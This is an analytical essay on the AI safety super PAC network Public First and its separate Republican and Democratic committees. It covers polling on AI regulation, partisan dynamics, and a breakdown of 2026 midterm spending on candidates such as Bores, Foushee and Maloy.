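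Support for having rules was much less partisan. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) notes that Gallup did not ask which rules people meant, and people may agree more easily when they don't have to name one. But University of Maryland researchers did ask about specific proposals in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (CISSM, 2025). Majorities of both parties favoured all five domestic AI regulations in the survey, which Congress was then considering, even though many respondents accepted that regulation might harm innovation. In December, *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) also found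 similar support for more AI regulation in both parties.

The best sign that AI was still an unusual issue is *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposed preemption. It surveyed 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November 2025, just as Public First was launching. When asked about regulation of business in general, 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans worried more about too little than too much. For AI, the figures were 71% and 62%. The gap between the parties was 9 points for AI, compared with 40 for business in general, because Republicans who disliked regulation in general were making an exception for AI.

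The same poll gives a hint of how quickly they might stop. When the question mentioned a bill in Congress but no party, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said that states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. A later question explained that Republicans wanted to put preemption into the defence bill and that Democrats opposed it. This time, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans wanted it kept out, widening the gap from 10 points to 33. But the second question also brought in national security and set out each party's arguments. A proper test would give half the respondents the same question without the party names. Still, the change is in the direction that Zaller and Lenz would predict.

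Demand Progress also asked Democrats what they would do if their own Democratic member of Congress supported the bill, after telling them that it came mainly from Trump and some Republicans. About half said they would be more likely to back a primary challenger. That is easy to say in a poll, and if Lenz is right, few of them would actually vote on the issue. Still, a Democratic member who read the poll might not want to take the risk. The threat of a primary could therefore discourage compromise among Democrats as well as Republicans, and a federal law would need some members of both parties to compromise.

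### Where the politicians stood

Politicians were further apart on AI safety than voters were, though neither party had fully settled on a position. The two state legislators best known for AI safety bills, Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California, were both Democrats running for the House. Wiener wrote a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, but California's Gavin Newsom, the most prominent Democratic governor, vetoed it. In September 2025, Newsom signed a milder transparency law by Wiener.

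Some of the difference between the parties predated Trump's alliance with the AI industry. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican local officials were less supportive than Democratic ones of government regulation and of policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. But support was growing, and by 2023 a majority of the Republicans favoured regulation too, despite their party's usual dislike of it.

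By November 2025, national Democrats had found that AI suited their existing arguments. Weigel reports that the party won that month's elections wherever its candidates campaigned on limits to AI, for instance by demanding that companies pay more for the energy their data centres use. Attacks on "Big Tech" also fitted the Democrats' wider complaint about billionaires. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said that "the AI industry controls this White House". This line is effective with Democrats, but a Republican who agrees with Murphy about AI also has to accept an insult to his own president.

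Trump's push for preemption gave Republicans a clear cue in the other direction. Republicans had fallen in line behind Nixon's price controls, but Nixon had almost all of Washington with him, whereas prominent conservatives were openly disagreeing with Trump. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate and make laws on AI". Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser on it, David Sacks, represented Big Tech. Toscano wanted Trump to listen instead to religious Americans, workers and campaigners for children's safety. Together with Blackburn, the 17 Republican governors and the 99–1 vote in July, this was far more Republican dissent than climate policy had attracted for many years.

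These Republicans did not necessarily support AI safety laws. Greene argued for states' rights, and a person can believe Georgia should be free to regulate AI without wanting it to do so. She was also leaving Congress, so she had no primary to fear. Others cared about children or jobs and had said little about the most advanced models. The Republicans who resisted preemption did something valuable by keeping the issue open within their party, but no Republican was as well known as Bores and Wiener for writing safety requirements for AI companies.

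Some donors in the AI safety movement worried in late 2025 that the candidates who most emphasized AI safety were all Democrats, and that funding them might deepen the partisan divide. The essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, written while Republicans held power in Washington, warns that the cause was starting to look "kind of left-coded" and might become partisan, as climate change did. It argues that appealing to everyone's interest, such as the survival of humanity, does little to prevent this. Climate campaigners made such appeals too, but their proposals threatened particular industries and resembled what the left already wanted. AI safety has the same weakness because "regulate tech companies" sounds left-wing, although "beat China" sounds right-wing.

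The essay recommends that AI safety organisations stay out of unrelated political fights, that their public figures keep quiet about their other causes, and that the movement look for champions in both parties. Research on climate change best supports the last recommendation, because Merkley and Stecula traced Republican scepticism to messages from party leaders, and a researcher's opinions about housing or the Middle East reach far fewer voters than a senator's speech. A reply beneath the essay lists Republicans who had already expressed serious concern about AI, including Blackburn, Greene, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida. It also notes that Trump called AI "scary" in 2024.

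### Which party voters trusted on AI

Neither party yet had a clear advantage with voters on AI. In late December 2025, YouGov asked 1,081 adult citizens which party would do a better job on a long list of issues (*Party Handling of Issues*, 2025). On AI, 18% chose the Democrats, 20% chose the Republicans, 30% saw no difference and 33% were not sure. On immigration, by contrast, 74% chose one party or the other.

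A near tie can also occur on a hard-fought issue where both parties have many loyal supporters. On taxes, for example, 31% of Americans in the same poll chose the Democrats and 32% the Republicans. But on AI, 63% had not picked a party.

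## Why give each party its own super PAC?

Carson and Stewart launched Public First when most voters still preferred neither party on AI. Both men say AI is not, or should not be, a partisan issue, but neither appears to have publicly explained why their network needs a separate super PAC for each party. One committee can legally support both Democrats and Republicans. The network has such a committee, Public First PAC, but has used it only to collect money and pass it on.

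### What the founders have said

Urwin, writing about the launch, says the two party committees are meant to help elect both Democrats and Republicans who support stricter AI rules. A single committee could also do that.

Carson described his aims more fully in March 2026 to the political journalist Chuck Todd, in The Chuck Toddcast's *Interview Only w/Brad Carson*. He said that AI "should not be a partisan issue". When candidates ask what they must believe to earn his support, he tells them they need only believe in "having a democratic debate about AI". He thinks that debate is missing in crypto, where a super PAC has made it impossible for politicians to oppose the industry. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he said candidates should not have to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep" if they take up AI policy. Candidates in either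 party can face an expensive primary, so this aim explains why the network spends money in both parties, but not why the money goes through two committees.

Stewart called AI regulation "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan" in a June 2026 interview with Deseret News (2026). He was relying on surveys in which about 80% of voters wanted guardrails on AI even if that slowed its development. If Republicans and Democrats want the same thing for the same reasons, one committee should be enough, but two make more sense if voters agree on the goal and distrust anyone from the other party who promotes it. Neither founder has said this, so any account of their reasons is an inference from how primaries work and what happened to similar groups.

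### What a separate committee can do in a primary

If Zaller is right that people keep the ideas they hear from politicians they trust, Republican primary voters will accept an argument for AI rules more readily from another Republican. A campaign group called Humans First, which grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, tried to unite both sides. It launched in March 2026 with a left coalition and a right coalition under one nonpartisan name. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally before the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, led the right coalition. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and the left coalition began to form its own organisation.

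Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint group had been a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because left and right use different words and organise differently. She also said that people in a movement have to trust each other, which is hard when half voted for Trump and half for Kamala Harris. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* also reports this explanation, but adds that conservatives with access to Trump had been attacking the group's ties to the left. Those attacks seem to have played a large part in the split.

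Humans First is only a rough comparison, because it needed activists who would turn up to meetings together, while a super PAC has no members. Few people who get a mailer from Defending Our Values PAC will know who runs it. The messenger probably matters more to candidates, local party officials and reporters, who do know. Stewart has good standing with them. Six weeks before Public First launched, he became chair of the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump (*AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*, 2025). He told Deseret News that he was "disappointed" by the White House's move against state AI rules, and in the same interview he welcomed its plans for early government testing of new models. If Carson had made the same criticism of Trump, it would have sounded like ordinary Democratic opposition.

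However, the network has also promoted Republicans under its bipartisan name. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that Public First Action, the network's bipartisan nonprofit, announced the campaign itself. The campaign began with more than $7 million of advertising featuring Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody. The founders may have had other reasons to use the nonprofit, but they evidently did not think a bipartisan sponsor would do a Republican serious political harm.

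Separate committees also make it easier to hire. Campaign firms usually work for one party, and a firm that takes money from a group electing the other side's candidates may have to explain itself to its regular clients. Conservatives do check for ties to the other side. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a right-wing group that investigates nonprofits, objected that Humans First was raising money through a progressive platform, and Berrien, in *Fake MAGA?*, attacked the group for using a "leftist network" to set up protests. In June 2026 filings, Public First's Republican committee paid ColdSpark and its Democratic one paid Bryson Gillette, so neither firm had to bill a committee that supported both parties.

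Donors might have similar scruples, and a loyal Republican could give to Defending Our Values PAC without paying for a Democrat's advertisements. But hardly any had given large sums by the end of September 2026. The committee had by then raised only about $170,000 from outside the network, according to Transformer's figures. Of that, $150,000 came from two AI researchers, Jan Leike and Todor Markov, who each gave an equal amount to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

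Separate super PACs would also help the network defeat candidates. If a committee that also elects Democrats attacks a Republican congressman in his primary because he supports preemption, his allies can say that Democrats are trying to choose the Republican nominee. A Republican committee can instead argue that he has sided with technology companies against families and his own state's legislature. Similarly, the Democratic committee can accuse a Democrat of helping Trump's friends in the AI industry without Stewart having to put his name to the accusation.

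### A Republican primary under each design

The 2026 Republican primary in Utah's 3rd District gives an idea of how much protection the separate committee offers. Celeste Maloy, the incumbent, faced Phil Lyman, a former state legislator. Defending Our Values PAC spent nearly $880,000 on advertisements for her in about a week, and by mid-June Deseret News (2026) put the total at just under $1 million. Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and ran for his seat when he resigned in 2023. Stewart said the committee had interviewed her about AI like any other candidate.

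Lyman presented the money as proof that Maloy was helping Anthropic shape the rules for its own industry. He also complained that she had spoken up for data centres in a debate without mentioning the committee, which takes no position on them. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he said. Maloy answered that her campaign could not coordinate with outside groups and that she was running on her conservative record.

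If the founders had built only a joint committee, it would have reported spending on Maloy in Utah and Alex Bores in New York within days of each other. Lyman could have put both names on a mailer and asked why a group backing a Manhattan Democrat also wanted Maloy in Congress. Maloy could have disowned the advertisements, which would have wasted them, or defended the committee and had to explain its support for Bores to Republican primary voters. Bores would have had a similar problem, because Manhattan Democrats might well have turned against a candidate whose supporters were also working to keep a Republican in the House.

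Carson and Stewart chose a design in which the Republican committee's reports list only Republican candidates and a former Republican congressman from Utah runs the committee. Lyman could still have tied the committee to Democrats. Deseret News reported that a Democrat had co-founded Public First, and Jobs and Democracy PAC openly lists Defending Our Values PAC as an affiliate. But he would have had to explain the links from the committee to its nonprofit donor, from the donor to Carson, and from Carson to Bores, which is hard to fit into a thirty-second advertisement.

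Lyman may not have needed the connection anyway, because he could simply attack the AI company's money. In the Democratic primary in Utah's 1st District, Nate Blouin was making nearly the same complaint about the other network. Leading the Future's Democratic committee had reserved $450,000 of television time for his opponent, Ben McAdams, and Blouin said billionaires were trying to buy the seat. Having a separate committee for each party does not address this kind of resentment, which was strong in both primaries.

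### The same design in the crypto and AI industries

Fairshake had already used separate committees for each party for crypto in 2024, so Public First's two super PACs are not clear evidence of a plan to keep AI regulation from becoming associated with one party. Fairshake's affiliate Protect Progress supported Democrats, and its affiliate Defend American Jobs supported Republicans. Leading the Future copied the arrangement, with Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, as NBC News reports.

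These industries had reason to fund candidates in both parties because control of Congress changes often, and a lobby with allies in only one party may lose everything in a single election. Public First had the same reason, since a federal AI safety law would need Republican votes in the Senate. Having one committee for each party does not by itself show whether a network's founders hoped to keep an issue bipartisan or simply wanted as many votes as possible.

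An equal split of the money doesn't settle whether a group is bipartisan either. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future gave exactly $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. By the end of September, Public First had sent its Democratic committee more than twice as much as its Republican one. The industry's network looks more bipartisan on that measure, although its donors were probably trying to win favour with both parties. Talk of rising above politics is no better evidence, because Leading the Future does it too. Its spokesman told NOTUS that the group would back leaders who "set aside politics" to pass a national framework.

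The two motives can lead to different spending. A lobby that only wants votes can support likely winners and let them stay silent on its subject, as Fairshake did. Founders who want to keep AI safety from becoming a Democratic cause need Republicans who talk about it in public, and should be willing to spend more on one of them than on another Democrat who already agrees. Public First Action's $15 million campaign for Republicans who had backed guardrails fits the second pattern. Carson also told Todd that the network spends part of its money supporting likely allies and part making voters more aware of AI. Carson and Stewart plausibly want to keep the issue bipartisan, in addition to wanting votes, but the evidence for this comes from their statements and their choice of candidates.

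The industry's experience also shows a limit of the design, because a separate committee under the same management did not satisfy people who object to any help for the other party. American Mission existed to support Republicans, but Trump's allies were still annoyed that Leading the Future did not spend everything on his agenda. The industry then set up the Innovation Council to boost candidates loyal to Trump. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* describes the new group as an attempt to placate Trump's allies.

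### One committee or one party

A single bipartisan committee would have been cheaper to run and easier to explain. With Republicans and Democrats on the same list, it would also have reminded each party that the issue crossed party lines. But the founders left Public First PAC out of the advertising, which suggests they did not think these benefits were worth the risk.

Another possibility was to give up on Republicans. Democrats had written the AI safety laws in New York and California, and Democratic voters were becoming more worried about AI than Republican ones. In *The Flood*, an essay on how AI safety donors should spend their money, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht sets out the pragmatic case for working mainly with the Democratic coalition. The argument is that Democrats will drive technology regulation whatever anyone does, and that no Democrat can win while opposing unions, child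 safety groups and public opinion, so a donor can either join that coalition or spend the money on something else. Leicht takes this argument seriously but disagrees with it.

The bet looks best in the states, where a Democratic governor and legislature can pass a law without any Republicans. In Washington, even a Democratic majority would probably need some Republican senators, who would have learned by then that AI safety supporters pay to defeat them. Separate committees for each party let Carson and Stewart make part of this bet without committing to it. They could send most of the money to the Democratic committee while good Democratic races were available, and keep a Republican committee ready with a record, a treasurer and a Republican in charge.

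### Many groups instead of one network

Leicht wants AI safety donors to fund many separate organisations, each aligned with a different political camp. He expects employees of AI companies to become very rich when their firms go public, and many of them to want to influence policy. Only a few groups can currently spend such sums well. If all the money goes through them, he argues, opponents have one easily recognised cluster to attack. They can raise money by warning about it, run advertisements against it, and spoil its work for a fraction of what it spends.

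A single large network also draws opposing spending from its rival. When Public First endorses a candidate, Leading the Future has a reason to defeat that candidate, both to keep an opponent out of Congress and to show that it can, so the two spend in the same districts. Leicht's main example is Bores's New York primary, where both networks spent heavily and Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. He thinks fights like this have frightened politicians away from AI altogether. Leicht gives the industry much the same advice in *Failing the Future*, because a contest between two camps turns separate policy questions into a vote for or against AI.

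He also argues that a candidate's willingness to work with advocates of AI regulation may depend on who those advocates are. A candidate on the unconventional right might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology might support strict rules for the few most advanced models if the usual advocates of regulation stayed out of it. A left-wing populist might want to talk about the dangers of AI but refuse to deal with anyone connected to an AI company. Having two committees helps Public First with differences in party but little else, because the same nonprofit funds both and they serve the same platform.

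Leicht illustrates the drawback with a bill. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have written the strictest state rules for advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's AI testing centre, and in return it would have preempted many state laws on AI development. Leicht liked the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Carson also runs, campaigned against it with advertisements attacking Trahan over preemption. Leicht accepts that this was a reasonable tactical choice, since a better bill might come later. He objects that no comparably strong safety group was there to support the draft, so a politician who wanted to trade preemption for safety rules had no such group to work with.

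Two groups founded in 2026 come closer to what he has in mind. One, the Alliance for a Better Future, belongs to the social conservative movement. Brad Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*, traces it to a group chat of conservatives who fought the moratorium on state AI laws in the summer of 2025. They met that September and chose the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that Congress should override state laws only if it passes strong protections itself. The alliance launched in March 2026 with the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and the Institute for Family Studies among its members. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), it planned to spend at least $10 million that year on lobbying and public campaigns.

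The alliance's position on preemption is close to Public First's, but it argues from family life, human dignity and the proper limits of central government. In its launch statement, carried in the Institute for Family Studies' *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), it stresses that Republican primary voters in particular want guardrails. Stewart can make similar arguments, but he makes them as co-founder of a network with a Democrat. The alliance's members were established conservative organisations long before they took up AI.

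Democratic organisers founded the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, which launched in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). It had raised about $5 million and hoped to raise another $15 million. Besides AI safety rules, it wants stronger workers' rights and an end to what it regards as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. A Republican committee could hardly share a parent organisation with a group that campaigns in those terms, and Guardrails Alliance does not have to soften its message to accommodate one.

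Neither group proves that independence brings the benefits Leicht expects. Guardrails Alliance spent $250,000 supporting Bores, according to Blavity, and another super PAC, You Can Push Back, also supported him. The safety side had several independent groups in New York, all in the same fight. The two alliances also have their own priorities. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Leicht himself worries that a popular movement would concentrate on everyday grievances and drop the catastrophic risks. A group that exists to protect families or workers would probably be even less willing than Carson's to accept a bill like Trahan and Obernolte's, which offered safety rules for the most advanced models and took away state laws.

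Relying on the same donors could also undo the advantage of having separate groups. Humans First became strongly conservative, but critics still pointed to its loan from the Center for AI Safety and to that centre's past funding from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who gives to AI safety causes. The Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, said that the movement hires Republicans "to provide them cover". If a few hundred employees of AI companies paid for a dozen new organisations, opponents could link those to the same donors too. Leicht's plan needs groups with their own reputations, which he admits take time and experienced people to build.

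Concentrated money is more effective when a politician is in danger. Carson told Todd about a House primary in North Carolina where each candidate spent around $100,000 and super PACs spent a couple of million dollars on each side. A small group would have made little difference there. Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June 2026 after paying its affiliates, while Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000. In a June press release quoted by Axios, Carson promised that no official who backs safeguards will stand alone. That promise is believable only from someone who can spend large amounts quickly. Leicht reports that campaign professionals defend the spending on Bores in this way. Leaving him without help might have given Leading the Future the reputation for ending careers that Fairshake earned in 2024.

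Leicht answers that a large sum does much more to make a politician care about AI than to win a hard race afterwards. The New York result is consistent with this, but it is only one race, and Bores might have lost by more without the help. Adam Kovacevich, a technology lobbyist, told Fortune (2026) that New York was the only election so far in which both sides had fought over the same race, and that it was too early to call any strategy a complete success or failure. AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million by then, slightly more of it on the safety side, and Fortune judged that the companies behind them had gained very little.

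The two kinds of organisation are useful at different times. A Republican who is still undecided about AI may listen to the Alliance for a Better Future, because it already speaks for people in his party. Once he has defended a state AI law and a rival has $2 million to spend against him, he needs a committee like Stewart's, which can put nearly $900,000 into a primary in a week.

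## Which candidates did each committee back, and was the money balanced?

Stewart's Republican committee, Defending Our Values PAC, supported eight candidates in the 2026 elections, and Carson's Democratic committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, supported five. But the Democratic committee spent more than twice as much, because it put $15 million into one Manhattan primary. Whether the network's spending looks balanced depends mostly on how much weight one gives that race.

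### The candidates

The sums below are the independent expenditures the two committees had reported to the FEC by 1 December 2026. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported $18.49 million, according to Transformer.

| Candidate | Party | Contest | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | Democrat | New York 12th, primary | $15.03 million for | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat | North Carolina 4th, primary | $1.62 million for | Won |
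| Gabe Evans | Republican | Colorado 8th, general election | $599,445 against | Lost |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7th, primary | $570,204 for | Won |
| Colin Allred | Democrat | Texas 33rd, primary and runoff | $399,676 for | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7th, primary | $263,250 for | Won |

Defending Our Values PAC spent $7.88 million, also according to Transformer, and all of it concerned Republicans.

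| Candidate | Party | Contest | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th, primary and runoff | $1.49 million for | Won |
| Celeste Maloy | Republican | Utah 3rd, primary | $998,739 for | Won |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd | $959,908 for | – |
| Alexandra Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th, primary | $904,612 for | Won |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th, primary | $857,426 for | Won, then lost in November |
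| Kevin Hern | Republican | Oklahoma Senate, primary | $808,341 for | Won |
| John Cowan | Republican | Georgia 11th, runoff | $758,576 for | Won |
| Dan Franzese | Republican | Florida 25th, primary | $740,265 against | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska Senate, primary | $262,625 for | Won |
| Briscoe Cain | Republican | Texas 9th, primary | $98,042 against | Lost |

Most of the primary results come from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), which reported on 9 July that the network had backed candidates in 11 races and that all but Bores had won. The count excludes Marques because Defending Our Values PAC bought its first advertising for him eleven days later.

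Carson told CNBC that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. NDTV Profit reported that the group backed 17 candidates for Congress, ten of whom won in November.

### How balanced was the money?

The two committees spent $26.4 million between them, and the Republican one accounted for 30% of it. Without the money spent on Bores's Manhattan primary, its share would be 70%. A critic can therefore call the network mainly Democratic, while a defender can point out that the Republican committee did most of the spending outside that race.

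Citation Needed, which also uses FEC data, counted only $13.2 million for Bores in October. This lower figure hardly changes the overall split between the parties, since money for or against Republicans makes up 32% of Citation Needed's total.

The two committees' filings also leave out money the network gave to other groups. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reported that Public First Action sent $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that then advertised for Manny Rutinel in a Colorado House primary. The network also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Both candidates were Democrats, so including these payments lowers the Republican share to 25%.

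Public First PAC does not change these figures because it only passes money on. The party committees report spending the money it gives them, so adding its transfers would count the same dollars twice.

| What is counted | Republican side | Total | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two party committees | $7.9 million | $26.4 million | 30% |
| The same, without Bores | $7.9 million | $11.3 million | 70% |
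| The two committees plus the money for Rutinel's and Wiener's supporters | $7.9 million | $31.4 million | 25% |
| The same, without Bores | $7.9 million | $16.3 million | 48% |

The last row is probably the fairest guide to how Carson and Stewart chose when they were free to. Leading the Future had picked Bores as its first target, and the founders had promised that no official would stand alone, so they could hardly leave him without help. In the other races they had more freedom, and they divided the money almost equally. But the $15 million still went to a Democrat, and it was nearly twice the Republican committee's total spending.

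The network says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, according to NDTV Profit, about twice the $31.4 million above. The figures differ mainly because the trackers and the network count different things. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its data cover independent expenditures, transfers between committees and donations by AI companies' employees, all in federal elections. That leaves out most issue advertisements and any help for a candidate for governor.

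Besides its $15 million campaign for Republican members of Congress, Public First Action ran advertisements for Byron Donalds in the race for governor of Florida, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. If it spent the full $15 million, the known total rises to $46.4 million and the Republican share to 49%.

That leaves almost $17 million, which could have paid for more issue advertising, state races, polling or staff. The Republican share of the $63 million would be 36% if all of that money helped Democrats and 63% if it all helped Republicans. It isn't possible to narrow this range much from public records, because the nonprofit does not have to report most of that spending.

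Issue advertising also has a different effect from primary spending. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the Republicans in the $15 million campaign, was not on the ballot in 2026. Praising him rewards a Republican for supporting AI rules and shows others they might be rewarded too, but it doesn't add anyone to Congress. Most of the network's known money for Democrats went into contests that could put a new supporter in the House.

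### Alex Bores in New York

Few state legislators had done more on AI than Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed his RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, bringing it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final law. It still spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the tougher version, CNBC reports.

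Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million attacking Bores when Public First's Democratic committee entered the race on 19 February with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). Bores had been warning that such attacks would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, according to Newsday, and he was becoming nationally known as an underdog facing the technology industry's money. By the end of the race, much more AI money had been spent supporting him than opposing him.

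In March the two networks gave Transformer conflicting polls, which it reported in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. Public First Action's poll had Bores in first place with 20%, a point ahead of Micah Lasher. Leading the Future's had him at 11%, behind Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, at 23%. A poll for another candidate, George Conway, also put Bores at 11% and Schlossberg in front. Bettors on prediction markets correctly expected Lasher to win comfortably.

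The committee had spent only about $600,000 on Bores by then. It spent more than $14 million more over the next three and a half months. Axios reported in July that Public First Action gave the committee nearly $10 million in the second quarter alone. Other groups that favour AI safeguards also backed Bores, and together they spent $19 million on him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

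Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Schlossberg finished third with 10.8% and Conway fifth with 6.1%, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is "the Fight of Our Time"*. Judging by the other candidates' shares, Bores received roughly 35%, about three times his support in two of the three March polls.

The advertising may well have helped him get there. But voters who had started with Schlossberg or Conway needed another candidate once those campaigns faded, and Leading the Future's attacks had given Bores months of free publicity. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also contributed $10 million to support Lasher, which together with Leading the Future's $8 million nearly matched the $19 million for Bores. Eth's argument that early money has the most effect would also suggest that the last several million dollars had very little.

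A Bores victory probably would not have given AI safety another vote in Congress, since Lasher promised to pursue the same rules on AI that Bores wanted. Lasher also told both AI camps from the stage that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Winning the most expensive race either network entered would have given Public First a more expert and more committed member in place of one who already agreed with it. That has some value, since such a member could help write the bills. Adam Kovacevich, the technology lobbyist, told Rogelberg that the network had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, which it could not do after Bores lost.

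He also thought both networks were addressing politicians more than voters, and the result is harder to judge by that measure. Bores's loss might frighten a state legislator who is considering an AI bill, but the same legislator could see that $19 million had come in to defend Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed the next day that the primaries had hardly silenced candidates who wanted AI safety rules.

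The race also hurt Leading the Future, even though its side won. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give the group a second $25 million. He dropped the plan after OpenAI employees objected strongly to the campaign against Bores, according to NDTV Profit. If Public First had not defended Bores, the employees might have objected less, but they may have cared more about the attacks than about who answered them.

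### Valerie Foushee in North Carolina

The network's money is more likely to have decided the Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th District, held in early March. Representative Valerie Foushee was defending her seat against Nida Allam, a progressive challenger. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, so she already had a say in her party's position on the subject.

Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.61 million on Foushee between 19 and 23 February, including $1 million dated 23 February (Transformer). She won narrowly. By the end of February, the PAC had spent less than a third as much on Bores.

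In a close race, a large ad buy just before the vote could easily have changed the result. Nobody can show that it did, because many other things could also have moved a small number of voters. Allam probably had substantial outside help too, since this seems to be the North Carolina primary that Carson described to Chuck Todd.

The effect on policy is less certain than the effect on the result. A progressive who had beaten an incumbent backed by AI money would have had no obvious reason to help the AI industry, so the network may have gained no extra vote for regulation. But it did keep in Congress a commission co-chair who owed it some gratitude. After the November election, Foushee promised to regulate AI chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI.

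This choice also risked putting off progressive Democrats, who are among the voters most likely to support strict rules for AI companies. The network presented itself as a defence against AI money in politics, but here it used AI money to help an established politician against a challenger from the left. Some progressives may now see it as another group of technology donors.

### Celeste Maloy and Carlos De La Cruz

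Celeste Maloy of Utah had one of the more substantial AI records on the Republican side. She introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, according to NDTV Profit. In 2026, after the White House stopped an attempt in Utah to make AI developers disclose the risks of new models, she helped the state's lawmakers explain their approach to the administration, according to Deseret News' *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. Her ability to talk to both state lawmakers and Trump's White House about AI is useful to a network that needs Republican votes in Congress.

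She beat Phil Lyman in the June primary. The committee's $1 million probably contributed little to her win, since incumbents usually win their primaries and Leading the Future did not spend against her. She was running in the 3rd District after representing the 2nd, so the advertisements may have introduced her to some new voters. The money also gave Lyman grounds for his attacks on Anthropic's influence.

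Maloy, Stewart's former counsel, probably did not need persuading on AI either. The network may have hoped other Republicans would notice that it supported its allies.

Carlos De La Cruz had a much shorter record. The brother of Representative Monica De La Cruz, he was running for an open House seat in Texas's 35th District, around San Antonio. On his website, he supported developing both AI and cryptocurrency, according to the Texas Tribune. He also called for stronger export controls on semiconductors and better security at AI labs. Lab security is a rather specialised concern for a first-time House candidate, and it fits Public First's platform well.

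Defending Our Values PAC spent nearly $480,000 on him before the March primary, which sent him to a runoff in May. It then spent about $1 million more, and he won. Most voters probably knew little about either Republican, and Kalla and Broockman's research and Eth's argument both suggest that advertising has the most effect in such contests.

De La Cruz might have won without the committee, since his family name was already familiar in Texas politics. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that AI groups were spending on candidates who already agreed with them, and that new members may not have much influence over what Congress adopts. If Roberts is right, the network gained at most a likely vote by backing De La Cruz. It would need many such votes, or a few more senior allies like Maloy and Foushee, to pass a law.

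### Manny Rutinel and the hidden $2 million

Colorado was the only state where a party committee openly attacked a candidate of the other party. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $599,445 against Gabe Evans, a first-term Republican in the 8th District, one of the most closely fought in the country. Public First Action had already helped his Democratic opponent, Manny Rutinel, in the primary without telling voters.

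Rutinel was an obvious choice for the network. As a state legislator he sponsored the Colorado AI Act, a broad law that the state later repealed and replaced under pressure from the industry and the Trump administration. He also sponsored an unsuccessful bill to protect whistleblowers at companies developing the most advanced AI. He has ties to the AI safety movement and to effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long supported work on AI safety.

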